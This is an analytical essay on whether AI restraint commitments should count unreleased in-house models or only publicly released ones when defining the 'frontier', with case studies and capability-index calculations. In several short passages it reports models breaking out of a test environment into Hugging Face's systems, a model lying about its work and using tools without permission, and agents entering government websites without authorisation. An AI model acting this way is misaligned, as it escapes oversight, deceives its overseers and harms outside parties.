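# Which model marks the AI frontier for risk: the most capable one that exists or the most capable one released

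## What the AI frontier is and why promises of restraint refer to it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and planning a trip. "Frontier" is a relative term, so an unchanged model can fall behind the frontier when somebody builds a better one. A few companies develop frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By the end of 2025, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

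Some developers have promised to hold back in some way when they reach this frontier, and many people have asked developers to make such promises. A rule of this kind, called a restraint condition, limits what a developer trains, uses or releases, often by comparison with the best models around. That comparison looked simpler before companies began doing important work with models that nobody outside can use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that less than a week later, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

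### From training to release

The core of a modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network vast amounts of text and other data, and it learns to predict what comes next. According to a UK government discussion paper on frontier AI, the network's guesses are random at first, but by the end it predicts the next word of a randomly chosen document significantly better than people can. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

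In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the network further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage shapes how models behave and also teaches them to solve science problems and write code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time for each answer. Two companies could therefore start from equally good pretrained networks and end with models that differ considerably in capability.

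Developers save versions of the model during training and test what each can do, sometimes using a copy without safeguards. They may also invite government bodies or private evaluators to run their own tests.

The first people to use a new model are usually the company's own staff, who may use it to write code or to help design the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each used internally for months before the public sees them. Some models are never released. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described one of them as an internal-only research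 prototype that it had never meant to release, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

A developer that wants to go further can make a limited release, which gives access only to chosen outside partners. It can also open the model to everyone through a website, an app or a paid programming interface. The weights then stay on computers the company controls, so it can watch for abuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it unobserved and remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall it.

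One model from 2026 passed through most of these stages in public view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes early signs during training that the model would be unusually strong. For the first time, the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before wide use by staff, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to partner organisations that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company later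 developed its Claude Fable models to bring capability of that level to a wider public.

If Mythos Preview advanced the frontier, a rule could date the advance to the end of training, to 24 February, to the partners' first access or to the arrival of a comparable model that anyone could use. Those dates are weeks or months apart, and a company bound by the rule would have had to stop at a different point under each.

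### Why a developer that fears catastrophe builds strong models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with safety as its stated purpose. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that such a company needs to build large models even though it considers them dangerous. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers cannot easily study them without access to such systems. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers also need to see how techniques behave as models grow. If very large models turn out to be dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work with large models could do so.

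These are fairly good reasons for working near the frontier, but none of them requires a company to be first. A safety team could study most of the same problems on a model slightly weaker than a rival's best, though not any that appear only in the strongest system. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the strategy involves a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave safety researchers with systems far behind the frontier.

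Another argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it may matter who builds it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out of AI development would deprive people of the technology's benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on what builders do, rather than being fixed as in a dice roll. For example, it depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

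Critics doubt that a company can take part in the AI race and slow it down at the same time. Each stronger model from a safety-minded developer may push the others to move faster, and the developer may itself become less cautious under commercial pressure. Many of Anthropic's supporters shared at least the first worry. They saw a promise not to advance the frontier as a way for the company to keep up with the best models, do its research on them and have some influence over the industry without setting the pace. This is the basic purpose of a restraint condition, and it explains why such conditions so often refer to the frontier instead of a fixed level of capability. The promise restricts a company relatively little, since it may follow its rivals as far as they go, and it therefore offers little protection if they keep advancing.

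Nolan cites experts who argue that no single developer can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries and concluded that the United States could not pause at all, because China would not.

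Calls for restraint nonetheless grew through 2026, increasingly from inside the industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over what he saw as a race between his employer and OpenAI towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The same month five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Amodei, too, now wanted capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing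 risks could keep up.

Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

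At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's figures, along with some objections to the measure. A developer can calculate this loss before anyone has used the model, so a limit based on it would apply even to models that a company never intends to release, which a promise about product launches would not cover.

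### The risks that restraint is meant to reduce

Five kinds of catastrophic risk come up repeatedly in arguments about the frontier. Misuse means that people deliberately use a model to do harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Theft means that an outsider copies a model's weights, or steals the methods behind it, and gains its abilities without its developer's restrictions. Extreme concentration of power means that a small group with exclusive use of very capable AI becomes so strong economically or politically that democratic institutions can no longer check it. The last is a race in which competitors spend less time on testing and safeguards because they are afraid of falling behind.

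### One model, used only in-house

Suppose a company trains the strongest model in the world. It keeps the weights on its own computers, lets only its own staff use the model and has no plans to sell it. Has the company advanced the frontier?

One view is that the frontier is the most capable model that exists anywhere, released or not (the existing frontier). The main reason is that a model can do damage without being released. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives several ways this could happen: spies could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue its own goals and sabotage the company's research from within. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can switch off public access, but somebody may steal the weights as long as the company has them.

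On the other view, the frontier is the most capable model that the general public can use (the released frontier), so a more capable model that is not released does not advance it. The main reason is that an unreleased model does not change what most people can do. Criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot access, and competitors have no new product to match or imitate.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude later, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. Anthropic therefore did not advance the frontier of released models in 2022, but it may have advanced the frontier of existing models that spring, depending on what OpenAI and Google had internally at the time.

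## Two definitions of the frontier and the cases that separate them

Suppose that one number, c(m), measures how capable each AI model m is. The existing frontier E and the released frontier R at time t are then:

E(t) = the maximum of c(m) over all models that exist at time t

R(t) = the maximum of c(m) over all models that the public can use or download at time t

Every released model also exists, so R(t) is never higher than E(t). They are equal when the strongest model has been released. Otherwise, the frontier gap is E(t) − R(t) points. The gap can also be measured in time. If the best released model scores 150 today and a company first had a model that good four months ago, the gap is four months.

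The two frontiers usually move at different times. A company that trains the strongest model yet raises E(t) and widens the gap. If it later releases the model, R(t) rises and the gap narrows, but E(t) doesn't change. Either frontier can also fall, for example when a company withdraws its best public model. A rule should probably refer to the highest level reached so far, because otherwise the company might be forbidden to release its own model again.

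### Baseline and trigger

A restraint condition involves the frontier in two ways, through a baseline and a trigger. The baseline is the set of models with which a company compares its new one. The trigger is the act that counts as advancing the frontier, which might be training, internal deployment or release. The two are easy to confuse because the phrase "advance the frontier" covers both.

In a hypothetical example, the best public model scores 150 and a rival's unreleased model scores 160. The table shows what another company could do with a new model scoring 155 or 165 under four possible rules.

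| Baseline | Trigger | New model scoring 155 | New model scoring 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Release | May train it but not release it | May train it but not release it |
| Released models | Training | May not train it | May not train it |
| All existing models | Release | May train and release it | May train it but not release it |
| All existing models | Training | May train and release it | May not train it |

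If internal deployment were the trigger instead of training, the results would be nearly the same, except that the company could train a forbidden model as long as its staff did not use it.

Counting unreleased models as triggers makes a rule stricter, because the company can then break it without releasing anything. Counting rivals' unreleased models in the baseline makes the rule looser, because the company has a higher score to stay under. The strictest of the four rules therefore combines a baseline of released models with a training trigger, and the loosest combines a baseline of all existing models with a release trigger. Either of the other two can be stricter, depending on the case. A ban on releasing anything above the public best would stop the release of the 155 model but allow the training of the 165 model, while a ban on training anything above the best in existence would allow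 that release but stop that training.

Somebody who worries about dangerous models inside companies might therefore insist that "the frontier" must include unreleased models, and get a weaker rule than they wanted. In the example, the company could release its 155 model, improve the best publicly available AI by five points, and still truthfully say that it had not advanced the frontier, because its rival already had a better model. This would be true even if the rival never intended to release that model. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have raised the limit for every other company when it revealed in September 2026 that it had an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra.

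If the loosest rule's baseline includes all existing models, it includes the company's own. A model then becomes part of the frontier as soon as the company has trained it, so it can never exceed the frontier, and the rule permits every release. To prevent this, the baseline would have to leave out the company's own unreleased models.

Even then, two companies could keep making it permissible for each other to release models. Company A trains a model scoring 160 and keeps it in-house. Company B trains one scoring 170, and A may then release its 160 model because B has a better one. When A trains a model scoring 180, B may release the one scoring 170. The public frontier keeps rising without either company breaking its promise, and only the leader's newest model has to stay in-house at any moment.

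The choice of baseline affects which models Anthropic counts as advancing its own frontier. The company tracks its progress with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one capability score. To judge whether progress is speeding up, it fits a trend to the models that advanced its frontier. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the publicly released Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not count because the more capable Claude Mythos Preview already existed, although only selected partners could use it. Both Opus models were on the trend line of earlier frontier models, so each would probably have counted as an advance if Anthropic had compared it only with publicly released models.

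The wider baseline made sense for Anthropic's purpose because if Mythos Preview fell short of a dangerous level of ability, a weaker model would too, and the company did not have to establish this again. A company that used the same baseline for a restraint condition could have released both Opus models without counting as advancing the frontier, even though each release gave its customers a better model.

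### Many abilities instead of one score

No single score ranks models reliably enough for a rule triggered by any advance, however small. Claude Mythos 5, the next model in Anthropic's Mythos line, has an AECI of 161.3 (95% confidence interval 157.3 to 165.4). The best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). The intervals overlap considerably. Anthropic also recalculates every score when it adds new models and tests, so older scores shift slightly. A workable rule would count a difference as an advance only if it exceeded some margin, such as a minimum number of points.

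Models also differ in what they are good at. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, averaged a 51-fold one. Anthropic found that the newer model typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and rated the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the older model's, so it seems to have had the ability but used it less consistently. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on four of five research tasks but did slightly worse on a reinforcement-learning task with a four-legged robot. It also scored lower on two tests related to evading monitoring, where a lower score is reassuring.

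One answer is to define both frontiers separately for each ability. For an ability k, such as cybersecurity, E_k(t) is the best score of any model that exists at time t, and R_k(t) is the best score that a member of the public can get at that time. R_k(t) still cannot exceed E_k(t), but the gap may be large for one ability and zero for another, and different companies may lead on different abilities.

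The words "that a member of the public can get" matter because a company can let people use a model while blocking some of what it can do. In that case, asking whether the model is public isn't enough.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 went on general sale with additional classifiers, automated filters that look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs).

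When a classifier detects such a request in one of Claude's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 normally get an error message with the reason, but they can arrange to have Opus 4.8 respond.

Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Mythos 5 in most fields, but only about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 is far ahead on tests such as turning software flaws into working attacks. If the released frontier is defined by the weights, the gap between Anthropic's best model and its best public one closed on 9 June, even though ordinary customers had no more ability in cybersecurity than the day before.

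The restrictions on biology also cover substantial abilities. Anthropic gave six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than every specialist team, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of about 73 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that the model generally makes up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but the exercise was the strongest sign in any of Anthropic's tests that it might. Fable 5's users get the older model for frontier research in biology, while Anthropic is giving vetted researchers access to the full abilities.

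How much this lowers the released frontier depends on whether the filters work. Anthropic concluded from its own and outside tests that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. An ordinary user gets the abilities of Opus 4.8, while an attacker who gets past the filters has something closer to Mythos 5. The abilities available to attackers are more relevant to misuse, and they could change suddenly, without any new model or release, if somebody published a reliable way past the filters.

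Filters on requests do much less to prevent harm that begins with the model itself. Once Fable 5 was on general sale, other AI developers and governments could start relying on it. Anthropic therefore added two possibilities to its risk assessment that had not applied to Mythos Preview: the model might undermine research at other large AI developers, or decisions within major governments. The company still judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low. This kind of risk depends on where the model is running and what people trust it to do, so public release matters even when some of the model's abilities are blocked.

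### Limits on AI research

The filter on frontier AI development is the hardest to reconcile with a simple definition, because it blocks the work that produces the next frontier model. It covers tasks such as building pretraining software, connecting large numbers of computers for a training run and designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this danger was.

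At launch, the restriction was hidden from users. Fable 5 still answered such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers reacted angrily, the company apologised and made the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). These requests now go to Opus as well. While the restriction was hidden, an outsider who tested the model on AI development could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the limit of its ability, and so underestimated the existing frontier.

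Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. "This means the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases," he wrote. He has a point about the gap, because Anthropic's employees used the new model in their research and engineering before launch, while the filter kept outside AI developers at roughly the level of Opus 4.8 for the most sensitive work. The existing frontier for AI development moved, but the released one hardly did. Giving everyone full access would have closed the gap, but it would also have given every other developer a better tool for building stronger models, which Anthropic wanted to avoid. A developer that had promised not to advance the released frontier would therefore have reason to use the filter, while one that had promised not to widen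 the gap would have reason not to.

### Chosen partners and shelved models

Mythos 5 is in limited release, so it is neither an in-house model nor a public one. Under the definitions here, a limited release does not raise the released frontier, because the general public still cannot use the model. A rule triggered by release would need to specify whether giving a model to partners counts. A limited release differs from a public one because the developer chooses who gets access, not because it has fewer users, since a single large partner may have more employees than a small public product has customers. But if a vetting programme accepted nearly any professional, the model would be public in most ways that matter. It may be simplest to treat limited release as a separate trigger, between internal deployment and public release.

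OpenAI provided a different test case in September 2026, when it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

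Cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra left the released frontier at the level of GPT-6 Astra and its competitors. The existing frontier is harder to determine. If GPT-6.1 Astra was stronger than every other model, the existing frontier rose when OpenAI trained it, and cancelling the launch did not lower it. But OpenAI had already disclosed an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which may or may not have been GPT-6.1 Astra, and another company may have had an even stronger model.

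A shelved model can also influence later ones. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a brief summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. If that is right, work on the shelved model could contribute to later releases, even though a rule about releases would never have applied to the model itself.

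OpenAI found the problems by testing a trained model. A rule triggered by training would have had to stop the company before it had this evidence, based on a forecast of the model's strength. A rule triggered by release would have left time for tests but would not have restricted what staff did with the model in the meantime. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

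OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer, according to its *Path to Astra*. It restarted a large run on 28 August. In September it again paused the training of its most advanced models after agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI made these pauses because of what its own systems had done and the state of its safeguards, without using other companies' models as a baseline.

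OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "our new frontier model", which in a product announcement naturally means the best one on offer. The accompanying system card, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, more carefully describes it as "the first model we are deploying externally" to meet OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the capability levels in the company's safety framework. This wording compares GPT-6.2 Astra only with models OpenAI had released and leaves open whether an in-house model had reached that level earlier.

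### Versions without refusals, specialised models and better tools

Companies often keep versions of their models that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper (2026) describe these "helpful-only" versions in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and say staff use them for research and development. Some in-house systems can also read a company's private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which outside customers can't do. A company's internal and public versions of the same model may pose quite different risks.

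The public and helpful-only versions of a model may score about the same on ordinary tasks. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 in many of its chemical and biological evaluations and expected its dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, though it did not compare the two directly. But if a user asks for help with a weapon, the public version should refuse, while the helpful-only version usually will not. So even when a company has released its best model to everyone, there is a gap between the existing and released frontiers in how much help a user can get with such a request. Publishing the weights could close much of this gap, because outsiders could then remove the refusals themselves.

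A single score can overlook specialised models. A model that is excellent at designing and running AI experiments but mediocre at everything else might have an unremarkable average over many tests. It would then advance neither frontier, although it could contribute more to the next generation of AI than a better all-round model. Defining a separate frontier for each ability would include it. But if the rule covered too many abilities, almost every new model would qualify, since nearly any new model is the best in the world at something. The rule would have to name a few abilities that matter for catastrophic risk, such as cybersecurity, biology and AI research, and ignore the rest.

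Finally, an old model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Stix and colleagues distinguish a model from an AI system, which also includes components such as prompts and searchable databases, because these strongly affect what the model can do. Anthropic saw a modest example when it tested whether Mythos 5 could evade monitoring. Mythos 5 at first did worse than Mythos Preview, but came close to the older model's original score after either automated prompt improvement or some extra training on successful attempts. OpenAI likewise rated GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities by what it could do "with the right tools and access".

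A training trigger would miss an improvement that came only from better prompts or tools. A trigger based on internal deployment might catch it, but only if giving staff an improved system counted as a new deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that in-house systems may also change gradually, because they do not need the fixed versions and release dates that outside customers expect. There may then be no specific day when a company passed the frontier.

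The released frontier can also rise when outsiders build better tools around a public model. A rival that has promised to stay at or below the released frontier can then have a more capable model without breaking its promise, even though the public model's developer has trained and released nothing new. For a fair comparison, testers would need to give both the new model and the baseline models the best tools available at the time, and update old scores as tools improve.

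## How far unreleased models are ahead, and who can measure it

In early December 2026, Anthropic's strongest in-house model was probably about three months ahead of the best model the public could use. This estimate is based on Anthropic's own published figures and could be off by a month or two. OpenAI has published less relevant information, and there is very little evidence about most other developers.

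### How long the public has waited

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That score would have been enough for a gold medal. The company said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, released the following month, was a different model.

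The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are more exact. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. Outsiders had no official account of it until six weeks later, on 7 April, when Anthropic announced it and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger of the model acting against its developer's wishes. Outsiders could not buy a comparable model until Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. The wait was longer for cybersecurity, because Fable 5's filters pass those requests to a weaker model.

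The lead looks much bigger when measured by progress rather than calendar time. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made more than eight months' worth of progress in two months when it developed Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own trend also points to a large jump. Its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, so it came roughly five months early. These figures describe how long the improvement would have taken at the old pace, and customers waited less time than that because the pace had changed.

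OpenAI's unreleased model of September 2026, the one behind the proof of a Millennium Prize problem, may have reached the public sooner, after about two months. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that it was either GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, or a model built on the same pretrained network. Even if the guess is right, OpenAI may have changed the model considerably through post-training before releasing it.

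### Model 2

Other in-house models are never released. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described one that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Employees were using it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it routinely trains and tests without intending to release them, but the public has heard about very few of these.

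Model 2 scored about 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* equates with roughly a month of progress. Its lead was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and a reported 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 may come partly from an unusually poor result for Mythos 5, which scored below the older Mythos Preview despite having a higher AECI. But Model 2 also led Mythos Preview by eight points. These results suggest that a model can be only slightly ahead in general but well ahead at the work of developing its successors. Converting the leads into months would require a longer series of scores on the same test.

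Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI understates Model 2, because Anthropic had little reason to give a purely internal model a broad set of skills. He also infers that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, since Anthropic compared its improvement with the large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That inference is fairly weak, because Anthropic made the comparison to say that Model 2 had *not* made a jump of that size, which is compatible with a small lead. Anthropic did admit that it was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

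### Converting AECI points into months

Both the public Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it use item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and tests on a single scale. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each test b has a difficulty D_b and a steepness α_b, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

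A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known results. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests, so developers do not have to run every model on every test.

The unit is arbitrary, so a lead in points means little until one knows how quickly scores have been rising:

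months ahead = 12 × lead in points ÷ points gained per year

Kaplan published AECI scores in the same December post as Anthropic's pretraining losses. The strongest in-house model, dated November, scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above the 179.4 scored by Fable 5.2, the strongest public model. These scores come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

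Sources differ on the yearly gain. Anthropic's older trend was 13.6 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI found on its public index from September 2024 onwards. The commenter ptd, replying to Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, assumed two points a month, or 24 a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used 29 points a year, a trend taken from a graph in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

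| Points gained per year | November in-house model over Fable 5.2 (6.9 points) | Model 2 over Mythos 5 (1.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 6.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 24 | 3.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 29 | 2.9 months | 0.6 months |

Estimates of how far ahead unreleased models are differ by a factor of more than two, depending on which trend is used. The faster trends are probably the right ones, because the lead built up during 2026, after progress had sped up.

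Anthropic's dates support this without relying on a trend. Its in-house models scored 175.8 in August and 181.8 in September, so the company first had a model as good as Fable 5.2 at some point between those two, roughly two to four months before early December. Fable 5.2 only went on sale in November. This method also matches the definition of the gap in time.

The faster pace may not last, and people disagree about what caused it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have had the same one-off acceleration later, rather than a new kind caused by AI doing AI research. Under either explanation, it is reasonable to use the faster rate for the past few months. The explanations differ more in what they imply about future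 rates, and so about how many months a seven-point lead will represent in 2027.

### How far to trust the index

The scores are uncertain. In June, Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 extended about four points in each direction. If the December scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the measured lead of 6.9 points could reflect a true lead of about 1 to 13 points, or two weeks to five months of progress at 29 points a year. The range is probably narrower, because the two models took many of the same tests and an error in one score would tend to appear in the other.

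Scores from different publications are even harder to compare. The June system card from Anthropic (2026) gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3, but December's charts give 169.9 for Fable 5, which has the same weights. This difference of 8.6 points must come from changes to the tests, the scale or the way Anthropic ran the model, and it is larger than the November model's lead over Fable 5.2. Dividing December's 6.9 points by the trend of 13.6 that Anthropic fitted to scores from the spring is risky for the same reason.

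Smaller shifts in scores are common. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic calculated the score for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 tests instead of the usual 25, and that the scores of older models moved slightly on its new chart. The commenter ptd found a score of 177.12 for Mythos 5.2 in its system card, about 2.3 points below the December figure for Fable 5.2, and suggested that Anthropic had weighted the tests differently.

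Outsiders can't check the index either. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, but most of the tests are internal, and few results link them to the public tests. The reference page *Epoch AI* therefore warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's. Epoch gave Fable 5.2 about 173, six points less than Anthropic did. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Anthropic might tune its models more heavily for its own tests, which would inflate its scores relative to an independent evaluator's. If it tunes public and in-house models equally, the lead would be mostly unaffected.

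### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI has not published a capability score for its strongest in-house model, but on 22 November *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, including one that was still unreleased.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. At each point in a text, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

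L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased November model has 0.732. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has 0.237, and its strongest in-house model has 0.225. Taken literally, these losses mean that OpenAI's in-house model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 48%, and Anthropic's about 80%. Each company measured loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains in its summary of Kaplan's post, and some code is much more predictable than other code, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better.

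The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this as one reason why scores from different model families don't compare well. If one company's tokens were twice as long as another's, the same quality of prediction would give roughly twice the loss per token. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, but longer tokens would also make a slope steeper. It is safer to check whether each company's own curve has become steeper.

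OpenAI's curve may have a flaw of this kind. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a fairly small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

### Why loss misses much of a model's ability

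A developer measures loss before reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, so any improvement from those stages is invisible. 机器之心 lists several examples from Anthropic's and OpenAI's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
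| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

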